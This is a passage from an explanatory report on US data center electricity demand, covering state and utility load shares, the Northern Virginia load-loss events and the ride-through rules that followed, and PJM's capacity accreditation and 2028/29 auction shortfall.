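EPRI runs a program called DCFlex to demonstrate flexible data centers. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours when demand was high, mostly by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. A cluster of that size draws less than half a megawatt, so the trial showed that the software works but not that a company would do the same with a campus a thousand times larger. Google signed agreements the same year with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce AI work when they are short of power.

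For the July 2026 heat wave, PJM received approval to curtail data centers and other large loads "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). The Energy Department's emergency authorization let PJM direct data centers to switch to backup generation, but PJM never used it (Storrow, 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). Nobody yet knows how a region's data centers would respond to such an order.

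### Customers that already cut for payment

PJM did not need its emergency authority, partly because other customers cut back. It pays large energy consumers in advance to reduce their use when supply is tight, and on July 2 they cut about 6.1 GW, according to Micek. That is equal to nearly a quarter of the average demand of all US data centers in 2025.

The paid cuts also led to two different figures for peak demand that evening. Storrow reports 162 GW, PJM's second-highest ever. Micek reports 168.158 GW, which would break the 2006 record of about 165.6 GW, but this is a preliminary estimate of what demand would have been without the cuts. Anyone calculating data centers' share of a regional peak has to choose one kind of figure and use it for every year.

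Some factories are no easier to turn down than data centers. Fitzmaurice and colleagues describe an aluminum smelter that draws about 300 MW on average and cannot pause its furnaces without damaging equipment or spoiling metal. Its generators can run only the control systems. An electric steel mill is more flexible because it melts scrap in batches and can delay the next one. Bitcoin miners are among the users most willing to cut their demand. Electricity is their main running cost, so they shut down machines within seconds or minutes when power prices rise.

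A factory that cuts its power use usually loses production, and the payment for cutting has to cover that loss. A data center that has generators or can shift its work may lose very little, but it may have promised its customers uninterrupted service. Contracts therefore limit many data centers more than equipment does. Operators would have to write flexibility into new leases and service agreements before planners could count on data centers to cut their use at the peak.

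## Looking at states and regions

Data centers use 5% to 6% of US electricity, but their share is very small in many states and more than 10% in a few. Guidi and colleagues estimate that hyperscale data centers use 82 TWh, of which sites in Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa account for 48 TWh, or 59%.

### State shares

Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) divides the Harvard-led estimates by each state's 2024 retail electricity sales. The sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia, 13.1% in Iowa and about 10% in Nebraska, which has eight sites. Texas's 22 sites use more electricity than Nebraska's eight, but their share is about 1% because Texas uses about 475 TWh a year.

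| Place | Source and scope | Data center use | Share of electricity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Guidi and colleagues: 56 hyperscale sites, 2024–25 | 11.0 TWh | 18.6% |
| Oregon | Wirkkala and Ferreira: data centers of all types, 2025 | 14.0 TWh | About 23% |
| Virginia | Guidi and colleagues: 142 hyperscale sites, 2024–25 | 21.0 TWh | 15.5% |
| Dominion Energy's Virginia utility | Company estimate, reported by Fortune: its own data center customers, 2025 | | 28% of the utility's sales |
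| Iowa | Guidi and colleagues: 26 hyperscale sites, 2024–25 | 7.0 TWh | 13.1% |
| Nebraska | Same: 8 sites | 3.5 TWh | About 10% |
| Ohio | Same: 38 sites | 9.0 TWh | About 6% |
| Texas | Same: 22 sites | 4.6 TWh | About 1% |
| United States | Same: 403 sites | 82 TWh | 2.1% |

The Nebraska and Ohio shares use rounded state totals of 35 and 150 TWh. All the Harvard-led figures use the researchers' central load coefficient of 0.58. Using their lowest coefficient, 0.48, reduces Iowa's share to 11% and Nebraska's to about 8%, while using their highest, 0.70, raises Oregon's to 22%.

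The state figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only hyperscale sites that they could verify. The two Oregon rows differ by 3 TWh. The higher figure comes from *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), which used a commercial database that also covers small sites and telecommunications facilities. Part of the gap is growth, since the higher figure is for a slightly later period.

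### Oregon's decade

Data centers' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, according to the analysis by Wirkkala (of the consultancy ECOnorthwest) and Ferreira (of the University of Virginia). Fortune reports their estimate that data centers accounted for about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. Sales to all other customers combined therefore rose only slightly.

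Wirkkala and Ferreira project that data centers in Oregon will use 24.8 TWh in 2030. Their preliminary chart of future shares divides each year's use by the state's 2025 demand, about 61 TWh, which gives about 41% for 2030. But the 10.8 TWh increase in data center use from 2025 would also raise the state's total. If all other use stayed flat, data centers' share would be about 35%. The 41% is a fair measure of the projected load relative to today's grid, but it is not a forecast of the share in 2030.

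Even Oregon's statewide figure of 23% is an average of two very different regions. Eastern Oregon has 70 of the state's 111 operating data centers and 71% of the floor space. Most of the planned growth is in the west, where projects due in the next five years would add 80% to existing floor space, compared with 12% in the east. A utility in either region would therefore learn little about its own needs from the statewide figure.

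### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, more than in any other state except Texas, according to the EIA. Virginia's increase was equal to more than a fifth of the net national increase of about 133 TWh. The agency attributes Virginia's growth mostly to data centers but also mentions electric vehicles and the switch to electricity in buildings.

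The increase in commercial use of 30 TWh a year averages 3.4 GW. In the part of PJM's territory that covers Virginia, the summer peak rose by about 4.5 GW between 2019 and 2025, to 23.9 GW, so steady new commercial load could account for most of the rise. The winter peak rose by about 7.9 GW, to 25.4 GW, which is more than twice the increase in average commercial use. Colder weather and electric heating probably explain much of the rest, so attributing the whole 45% increase in the winter peak to data centers overstates their effect.

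PJM expects the area's summer peak to grow by 5.4% a year over the next ten years, down from 6.3% in its 2025 forecast. At the new rate, a peak of 23.9 GW would grow to about 40 GW in ten years, compared with about 44 GW at the old rate.

The same 30 TWh of new use is about 6% of Texas's electricity use, compared with about 22% of Virginia's. The 1% in the table understates large computing loads in Texas, because Guidi and colleagues left out cryptocurrency mines and any site that opened after April 2025. The EIA attributes the 13 TWh increase in Texas's commercial sales between 2019 and 2023 to both data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

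Electricity demand in Texas has tended to grow later than forecast. In July 2025, the EIA expected demand on the main Texas grid to grow by 14% in 2026, when large data centers and mines were due to open. A year later, it expected the 14% growth in 2027 instead, but that forecast held only until the state paused new connections.

Percentage growth can make a small state's increase look large. North Dakota's commercial electricity sales grew by 37% between 2019 and 2023, the fastest rate in the country, but the increase was only 2.6 TWh, less than a fifth of Virginia's. In New York, Illinois and California, commercial sales were flat or fell.

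### One load, three shares

Dominion Energy's Virginia utility serves most of the state's data centers. Dominion Energy Virginia's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) put their billing demand, the demand on which the utility bases its charges, at 4.2 GW for 2025. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, gives a load factor of about 90% for the industry. Together these imply:

4.2 GW × 0.9 × 8.76 = 33 TWh a year

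The 33 TWh figure is probably too high. Dominion estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity it sold in Virginia in 2025. If 33 TWh were 28% of its sales, the utility would have sold about 118 TWh, or five-sixths of all electricity sold in the state, even though another large utility and many cooperatives also have customers there. Billing demand can exceed what a customer actually draws, for example when a contract sets a minimum. If Dominion sold about 100 TWh, its data centers used about 28 TWh.

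| Divided by | Total in 2025 | Share if use was 28 TWh | Share if use was 33 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| US retail sales | 4,058 TWh | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Virginia retail sales | About 140 TWh | 20% | 24% |
| Dominion's sales | 100 or 118 TWh | 28% | 28% |

The Virginia total adds a year's growth to the 2024 figure implied by the Harvard-led study, about 135 TWh. The same servers account for less than 1% of the nation's electricity use but more than a quarter of one utility's business. A utility deciding whether to build a line needs the share of its own business, or a still more local figure.

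Dominion's data center demand is also concentrated in a few customers. Seven of the 54 accounted for 72% of it, roughly 3 GW, or an average of about 430 MW each. The other 47 averaged about 25 MW. About a fifth of the utility's sales therefore depend on the decisions of seven companies. Utility Dive reports that Dominion's data center demand has grown by 20% a year for ten years, about a sixfold increase.

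### Industry clusters too

Industry uses about 26% of the electricity sold in the United States, and its use is spread much more widely than that of data centers. Nearly every state has factories, farms and mines that buy a substantial part of its power. But some utilities have long sold much of their power to a single plant. Idaho National Laboratory's classification of large loads includes an aluminum smelter that averages 300 MW, or 2.6 TWh a year. At a utility that sells 10 TWh a year, that smelter would account for 26% of sales, close to the share that all data centers together have at Dominion.

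Some utilities have depended on industry even more heavily. Two smelters in western Kentucky once bought roughly two-thirds of the electricity sold by Big Rivers Electric, a power cooperative. After they ended their contracts in 2013 and 2014, the cooperative had far more generating capacity than its other customers needed. Local dependence on a few large customers, with the risk that they leave, is therefore an old problem.

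Single sites are now larger, more of them arrive at once, and they are built faster. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, quotes NERC's description of new large loads as "substantially larger and constructed more quickly than prior loads." The 2,250 MW campus that Amazon has described to Indiana regulators would have the capacity of more than seven such smelters.

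According to Oregon's records, facilities that opened there between 2021 and 2025 have, on average, more than three times the power capacity for computing of those that opened between 2010 and 2015. Planned hyperscale sites average 47.6 MW, compared with 1.6 MW for facilities that rent space to many small customers. The number of buildings is therefore a poor guide to growth in electricity demand.

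PJM already serves about 10 GW of computing sites of 50 MW or more across its territory and forecasts up to 30 GW of additions by 2030, according to a regulatory filing (PJM, 2026). A utility could plan for one smelter over many years, but dozens of comparable loads are much harder to plan for when each can be ready in about two years and a grid connection can take three to seven.

### Full substations and lines

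Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 100 MW. Planners count on only two, in case one fails, so the substation can serve 200 MW. If existing customers draw 170 MW on the hottest afternoon, the substation cannot also supply a 60 MW data center. The utility has to add a transformer or build another substation, even if the region has plenty of spare generation. The data center would use around 0.4 TWh a year, or 0.01% of US electricity.

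Planners apply the same rule to transmission lines. When one line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, so each line needs spare capacity to carry part of that power. A large new customer at one end of a network can use up that spare capacity on several lines.

Loudoun County, the center of Northern Virginia's cluster, ran into a transmission limit. In September 2025, Dominion expected new transmission equipment to remove the constraint in 2026 and sales to grow unusually fast as a result. Virginia's earlier sales figures therefore partly reflect how quickly the utility could build lines. A jump in 2026 would include delayed demand, so that year's growth rate would be a poor guide to later growth.

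*Oregon Data Centers* (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026) reports that some projects in Hillsboro, Oregon, near Portland, have struggled to get enough electricity to run at their full planned size. A data center running at half power adds as much to the number of data centers and total floor space as it would at full power, but it uses much less electricity.

Annual shares also don't show how data centers complicate spring and autumn maintenance. Christopher Pilong of PJM told a FERC conference in October that data centers' nearly constant electricity use makes those seasons harder to manage (PJM (2026)).

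### Losing 1,500 MW in Northern Virginia

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor, dropped off the grid in Dominion's area. Grid operators have long prepared for a large power plant to fail without warning, but they had much less reason to prepare for a large group of customers to disconnect. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what happened.

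At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Because many faults are temporary, automatic controls then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Two of the attempts coincided, so there were six faults in 82 seconds. During each one, nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

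Data centers protect themselves from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to stored energy until the grid recovers or backup generators start. NERC's discussions with the owners identified three common responses:

- **Battery systems** take over during the dip and return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.
- **Rotary systems** use a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.
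- **Counting controls**, which operators can add to different kinds of UPS, keep track of dips. Typically, three within a minute move the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it.

The counting controls disconnected most of the 1,500 MW. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The utility's equipment disconnected none of the load. Each data center's controls worked as their owners intended, but the owners had not designed them to account for how the utility tries to restore a line.

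When a large load suddenly disconnects, power plants are briefly producing more than is being used, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In this case, frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. NERC concluded that neither increase posed a serious risk that evening, but warned that larger losses of load could. Load that returns all at once can cause a second disturbance.

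### Larger losses since

Another loss of about 1,500 MW occurred in the same area on February 17, 2025. PJM recorded its largest such loss on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. A first group of data centers, drawing 2,970 MW, switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect from the grid too.

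Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or 3.8%. The two groups add up to more than that, perhaps because some load had already returned. PJM later reported a transfer of nearly 3.9 GW in a filing, so quoted sizes for the event differ slightly. Operators cut generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. NERC's standards allow 30 minutes.

The 2026 loss of data center load was two and a half times the size of the one in 2024, although the grid as a whole had grown only a few percent. National and even state shares of electricity use don't measure this risk, which depends on how many data centers are close enough to be affected by the same fault and how similar their settings are. If the same load were spread over forty states, a simultaneous loss of this size would be very unlikely.

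In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames poor coordination between the utilities' protection systems and the data centers'. Developers reused the same designs across campuses, so their sites tend to disconnect together. Savalia wants the industry to document what its equipment can withstand before regulators assume the worst, and wants utilities to publish how they try to restore lines. Savalia's employer has a stake in the rules, but NERC's account of the 2024 event supports the diagnosis.

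### The rules that followed

When NERC published its review in January 2025, it had no standards for data centers and asked whether it should register them. Its first strong step was a Level 3 alert on May 4, 2026. The alert sets out seven "essential actions" for grid operators and planners, such as listing the technical data they need from computing loads (NERC (2026)). The duties fall on the grid companies, which have to get the information from their customers.

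Texas was the first to set requirements for the data centers themselves. The state's utility commission required large loads to "ride through" disturbances, or stay connected during a brief dip, and the requirements took effect on August 1, 2026. On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year.

Those standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft of NERC's registration criteria would have started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher threshold could leave out many sites, since the median hyperscale site in the Harvard-led study has a capacity of 36 MW. How many it leaves out depends largely on whether regulators count each building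 separately or count a whole campus behind one connection as a single load.

According to PJM, NERC's first set of standards does not include minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency changes. Failure to ride through such changes caused the losses in Virginia. PJM expects the requirements in 2027, so on November 16 it asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 MW or more, effective January 16, 2027. NERC also sent FERC a proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

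Under PJM's proposal, a new site would have to show that it complies before it could connect. Existing sites would have one year from the effective date, or from the start of commercial operation if that is later. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centers had followed them. The deadline may be hard for older sites to meet. Savalia wrote in August that some data centers can adjust their settings, but others need equipment changes that take several years, and some installed equipment cannot ride through a disturbance at all.

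## Working out how much new generation is needed

Rules for staying connected protect the grid from losing data centers suddenly, but a region also needs enough power plants to supply them on its worst day. Planners work this out in megawatts of capacity, and annual electricity use does not appear in the formula:

New capacity needed = expected peak demand + reserve margin − capacity of existing plants + capacity of plants about to retire − demand that customers have agreed to cut − imports the region can rely on

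PJM sets its reserve margin so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. For the year from June 2028 to May 2029, that requires a margin of 20%.

PJM counts accredited capacity toward this target, meaning the part of a plant's rated (nameplate) output that it relies on when supply is tight. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) adds 20% to the forecast peak of 165,954 MW, which comes to about 199,100 MW of rated capacity. PJM's fleet has an average accreditation of about 78.3%, so the requirement is 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

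PJM then holds an auction in which it pays owners of power plants to be available that year. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) has the results, which fill in the rest of the formula:

| Step | Accredited MW |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 156,013 |
| Minus power plants in PJM that won contracts | 130,260 |
| Minus power plants outside PJM | 1,041 |
| Minus customers paid to cut their use | 7,017 |
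| Minus capacity from utilities that supply themselves outside the auction | 10,864 |
| **Shortfall** | **6,831** |

Plants about to retire have no separate line because their owners do not offer them, so they are already missing from the supply.

### What a megawatt of each kind of plant counts for

To accredit plants, PJM simulates its system over many possible years of weather and breakdowns and adjusts demand until shortages occur on 0.1 days a year. It then tests how much adding a little of each type of plant would reduce those shortages, compared with adding a plant that never fails. A rating of 59% means that 100 MW of that type helps as much as 59 MW from a plant that never fails.

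The table uses PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, the newest set. ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability, the technical name for this measure.

| Type of plant | Rating for 2028/29 | Rating for 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas, combined cycle (also uses waste heat) | 78% | 75% |
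| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 67% | 59% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 10% | 7% |
| Battery, 4 hours | 59% | 57% |
| Battery, 10 hours | 78% | 76% |

Winter explains most of the pattern. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the risk of shortages is moving toward winter, when demand peaks around dawn and solar panels produce little. Cold can also interrupt gas supplies, which is probably why a turbine with its own oil tank rates 17 points higher than one without.

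The battery ratings reflect how long PJM expects shortages to last. If every shortage ended within four hours, a four-hour battery would rate almost as high as a ten-hour one. Even the ten-hour battery is rated at only 76%, so some shortages in PJM's simulations must last more than ten hours or come too close together for the battery to recharge.

Each rating applies to one region and one year. Solar is rated higher in regions where supply is tightest on summer afternoons, and a technology's rating tends to fall as more of it is built.

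### Supplying one gigawatt of steady load

Suppose a data center in PJM's territory will draw a constant 1,000 MW. PJM's requirement is 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak, so the site adds 940 MW to it. Dividing by each rating for 2028/29 gives the rated capacity that would meet the need:

| Type of plant | Rated capacity for 940 MW accredited |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 979 MW |
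| Gas, combined cycle | 1,205 MW |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 1,403 MW |
| Battery, 4 hours | 1,593 MW |
| Onshore wind | 2,765 MW |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 9,401 MW |

Under PJM's formula, a gigawatt of load needs less than a gigawatt of accredited capacity. This is because PJM scales its requirement to the annual peak, which comes in summer, but much of the shortage risk comes in winter, when demand is usually somewhat lower. A data center's load barely falls in winter, so the formula probably understates how much capacity it needs. By the definition of accredited capacity, offsetting a constant 1,000 MW load takes 1,000 MW. Using that figure would raise every number in the table by about 6%.

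Analysts often mistakenly count the reserve twice by adding 20% to the load and then dividing by the plant's accredited rating. For a combined-cycle plant, that gives 1,538 MW instead of 1,205 MW. The 20% margin is in rated capacity and already allows for average breakdowns, so an analyst should use either the margin or the accredited figures, not both.

The ratings and the 0.9401 requirement factor must also come from the same auction. Using the newest rating for a gas-only turbine would raise its figure from 1,403 to 1,593 MW, but PJM will also have a new requirement factor for 2029/30, and lower ratings across the fleet tend to reduce that factor.

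The site needs energy as well as capacity, and it uses 8.76 TWh a year. The 9,401 MW of solar panels needed for capacity, running at an average of 20% of their rated output, would produce about 16 TWh a year. That is nearly twice as much as the site uses, but most of it would come at the wrong times. The batteries would produce no energy, and would meet the capacity requirement only because other plants generate more while the batteries charge. A region can therefore meet its capacity target and still burn more gas and coal.

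### When the need is smaller

The 940 MW assumes that the region has nothing to spare, that the site never cuts its use, and that it brings no generation of its own. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result:

| Assumption | Accredited capacity still needed | As combined-cycle gas |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes below | 940 MW | 1,205 MW |
| The region has 500 MW of accredited capacity to spare | 440 MW | 564 MW |
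| The site cuts 300 MW whenever the grid is short | 667 MW | 855 MW |
| The site agrees to draw nothing when the grid is short | 0 | 0 |
| The site brings a new 1,000 MW combined-cycle plant | 160 MW | 205 MW |
| The site brings a new 1,205 MW combined-cycle plant | 0 | 0 |
| "1 GW" is the size of the connection, and the site peaks at 590 MW | 555 MW | 711 MW |

The last row uses the earlier case of a data center that draws half its connected capacity on average and has an 85% load factor.

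#### Cutting at the peak

PJM rated customers' promised cuts in electricity use at 91% in the 2028/29 auction, so a promise to cut 300 MW replaces 273 MW of accredited plants. If PJM instead removed the 300 MW from its forecast, the requirement would fall by a similar amount, 282 MW.

In August 2025, PJM proposed a class of customers for whom it would buy no capacity and whose power it would cut first in an emergency. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, objected that this exceeded PJM's authority, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, thought data centers that want to run 99.999% of the time were unlikely to accept cuts. That standard allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but it applies to the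 computers, so a site with working backup generators could meet it even when its grid power is cut.

In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) authorized PJM to direct data centers and other large customers to run those generators as a last resort in an emergency. A second order covered three days in May. Because such orders last only a few days, planners cannot count on them when deciding what to build for 2028.

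#### Bringing a plant

If a data center builds its own plant, the grid does not have to supply that capacity, but someone still has to build it. A site with no grid connection may even need more capacity, because it cannot share reserves with anyone. Ten 100 MW turbines would carry the 1,000 MW load, but the owner might want three more to cover breakdowns or maintenance, for a total of 1,300 MW.

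The plant also has to be new. If a data center contracts for all the output of an existing 1,000 MW nuclear plant next door, the grid loses 960 MW of accredited capacity and is about as short of power as if the data center had connected to the grid instead. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants. In June 2026, it opened new proceedings on large loads for every regional operator it regulates, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

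Under PJM's voluntary plan, large customers who bring generation would get a faster connection for the new plant, Utility Dive reported. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants to make new generation a requirement. Its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would require each new data center of 5 MW or more to have a 15-year contract with a new plant in its own part of the grid. The plant would have to be large enough to cover the data center's load plus the reserve margin, and its output would have to match the data center's use hour by hour, so solar with batteries could qualify but solar alone could not. A data center without such a contract would buy one in a separate auction or accept cuts to its power supply.

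### PJM's shortfall for 2028/29

The July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement. PJM expects a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of the 20% target, which would still leave it with more capacity than its forecast peak demand. PJM writes that the shortage means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that it will fail to serve customers.

The same gap is 8,716 MW in rated capacity. That is how much would have to be built, at the fleet's average rating, for the new plants to be credited with the smaller amount.

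The 2028/29 auction was the second in a row to fall short. The 2027/28 auction fell 6,517 MW short, and the requirement then rose by 3,613 MW. Growth in the forecast peak accounts for only about 1,290 MW of that increase (1,374.5 MW × 0.9401). The other 2,320 MW was added because the requirement factor rose from 0.926 to 0.9401, which reflects new ratings rather than new customers.

Ratings also affected supply. The accredited gas capacity on offer rose by 5,550 MW, which PJM attributes largely to higher ratings, plants that switched to gas, and plants that had been excused from the previous auction. Accredited coal capacity fell by 3,541 MW, mainly because owners plan to close plants. New plants and upgrades to old ones added 525 MW, about enough for half of the 1 GW data center in the example.

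A higher price would have added little supply in the short run. The auction closed at its cap of $325 per megawatt-day. PJM estimates that without a cap, the price would have been about $555 in most of its territory, and total payments would have risen from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion for only 77 MW more. PJM cautions that sellers might have made different offers without the cap, and that a cap can discourage investment over time.

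The auction also took place only 23 months before the year it covered, instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build anything in response. New Jersey's regulators found in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that investors are also wary because of uncertainty about how many data centers will arrive and about PJM's plans to change the market's rules.

### How much of the shortfall is due to data centers

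Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers are responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the auction's $16.4 billion in charges. Over PJM's last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of charges, to data centers.

These are shares of cost, so the 38% figure does not mean that data centers caused 38% of the 6,831 MW shortage, or about 2,600 MW. When supply is tight, a little extra demand raises the price PJM pays every plant, so the share of the bill depends on prices as well as megawatts. The price cap also affects the share by holding down the total bill.

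An estimate in megawatts has to start with the load forecast. According to the American Public Power Association, data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in the forecast peak for 2027/28. At the 2027/28 auction's factor of 0.926, they added about 4,700 MW to the requirement, or 72% of the 6,517 MW shortfall. This counts only one year's additions. Utility Dive reported that the monitor called data centers the main reason for the shortfall and found that most of the load came from sites not yet built.

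For 2028/29, PJM would have met its target if the forecast peak had been 7,266 MW, or 4.4%, lower (6,831 ÷ 0.9401). PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, so it would have had enough capacity without them. In that sense, data centers explain the entire shortage.

#### Other causes that are each large enough

The same reasoning applies to power plants that have closed. PJM's review of the 2027/28 shortfall found that owners closed about 54 GW of capacity between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced the old coal ones and demand was flat, so reserves stayed healthy, but the region used up its surplus just before demand began to rise.

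Developers have also abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing agreements to connect, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. At the 2028/29 rating for combined-cycle plants, that gas capacity would count for about 10.5 GW. This is more than the shortage, so PJM would have met its target even with all of its data centers if developers had built the gas plants.

PJM blames these losses and delays on local permits, equipment shortages and construction time, and argues that its own connection process is now working. PJM runs that process, so its conclusion needs some caution. PJM also reports that a plant ready by June 2027 had probably applied to connect between 2015 and 2021, a wait of at least six years. But about 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have either signed agreements or been offered them, so the queue cannot be the only cause of their delay.

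A region can therefore run short of capacity without any new data centers if old plants close faster than new ones connect. Data centers' share of electricity use does not show whether this has happened. Suppose three regions each require 94 GW of accredited capacity. Two start with 95 GW and the third with 99 GW. Data centers use 7% of the electricity in each, roughly their share in PJM.

| What happens | Data centers' share of use | Result |
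|---|---|---|
| 4 GW of coal plants close and the gas plants due to replace them are late | Stays at 7% | 2.4 GW short |
| Data centers add 3.6 GW of steady load | Rises to about 12% | 2.4 GW short |
| Data centers add 3.6 GW in the region with more spare capacity | Rises to about 12% | 1.6 GW to spare |

The shares assume that average demand starts at 60 GW. Two regions have the same shortage but very different shares, and two have the same share but opposite results. This is because a shortage depends on supply and on all demand, not just the data centers' part that the share measures.

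In a comment that RTO Insider quotes, the market monitor accepts that supply in PJM might eventually have become tight without data centers, but says "that trajectory was relatively slow" and would have given the market more time to react. Its disagreement with PJM is therefore partly about timing.

### The national picture

NERC's latest long-term assessment, published in January 2026, forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more growth than NERC had forecast a year earlier. It also found that 13 of NERC's 23 areas face problems securing enough supply. In November 2025, NERC warned that much of the continent was at elevated risk of power shortages in extreme conditions, Utility Dive reported. NERC builds its outlook from utilities' and grid operators' own forecasts, so any inflated data center requests in those forecasts would also inflate NERC's.

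Developers are building quickly at the same time. Early in 2026, the EIA reported plans to add 86 GW of capacity during the year, which would be a record. PJM's newest ratings give a rough idea of how much of that would count when supply is tight:

| Planned for 2026 | Rated capacity | PJM rating | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 7% | 3.0 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 57% | 13.7 GW |
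| Wind | 11.8 GW | 37% | 4.4 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | About 67% | 4.2 GW |
| **Total** | **About 86 GW** | | **About 25 GW** |

So about 30% of the 86 GW would count, and batteries, which generate nothing, would supply more than half of that. The gas rating is midway between those for the two main kinds of gas plant. PJM's ratings are only a rough fit for the whole country, because much of the new solar is in sunnier regions with summer peaks, where it counts for more, and many batteries last less than four hours, so they count for less. Some projects will also have been delayed until 2027.

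Even so, 25 GW is large compared with the new load. Berkeley Lab projects that data centers' use will grow by 68 TWh in 2026, an average of just under 8 GW. Meeting the 224 GW of peak growth that NERC projects would take about 210 GW of accredited capacity by PJM's formula. Ten years of building at the 2026 rate would supply about 250 GW, which leaves 40 GW to replace plants that retire. In PJM alone, plants with 54 GW of rated capacity closed in thirteen years. The ratings of solar and batteries will also probably fall as developers add more of both, and the new capacity will not always be where the load is. The auction that left PJM 6,831 MW short brought in 525 MW of new capacity.

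### Building more or using existing plants better

The case for a large building program starts with PJM's lack of spare capacity. Nearly every plant offered in its last two auctions won a contract. PJM forecasts that its summer peak will grow by about 82 GW over 15 years, to 239 GW, and that winter demand will grow even faster. Data center demand could account for 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

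Waiting to add supply is also risky. PJM writes that a gigawatt of data centers can appear within 12 to 18 months, much faster than anyone can build plants that can run when needed. A region that waits until the load arrives will be short of power for years. The consultancy Synapse Energy Economics led a September 2026 study of this risk for the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would be unable to meet all demand on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*.

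New power plants also provide energy. Data centers that cut back for a hundred hours a year still need power in the other 8,660, and if it comes from old plants running harder, those plants will wear out sooner and burn more fuel. Cutting back doesn't replace a coal plant that closes.

People who favor making better use of the existing system point out that shortages happen in few hours of the year. The Duke study found room for 98 GW of new load nationally if that load cut its annual use by 0.5%, and PJM's gap is small by comparison. PJM would meet its target with no new plants if 7.3 GW of data centers agreed to stay off the grid in an emergency. Those data centers would make up about a quarter of the 30 GW of computing load that PJM expects to add by 2030.

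They also doubt the forecast. If the forecast peak were 4.4% too high, PJM would have a surplus instead of a shortage, and the forecast includes many data centers that developers have not built. A gas plant lasts for decades, so customers could keep paying for one long after the expected load failed to appear. Batteries, larger turbines at existing sites, oil tanks for gas-only plants, or keeping an old plant open a few years longer would all provide capacity sooner than a new plant. Under PJM's newest ratings, adding oil tanks to 10 GW of gas-only turbines would add 1.7 GW of accredited capacity.

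Both sides can accept all of these numbers, and five facts would do much to settle the argument:

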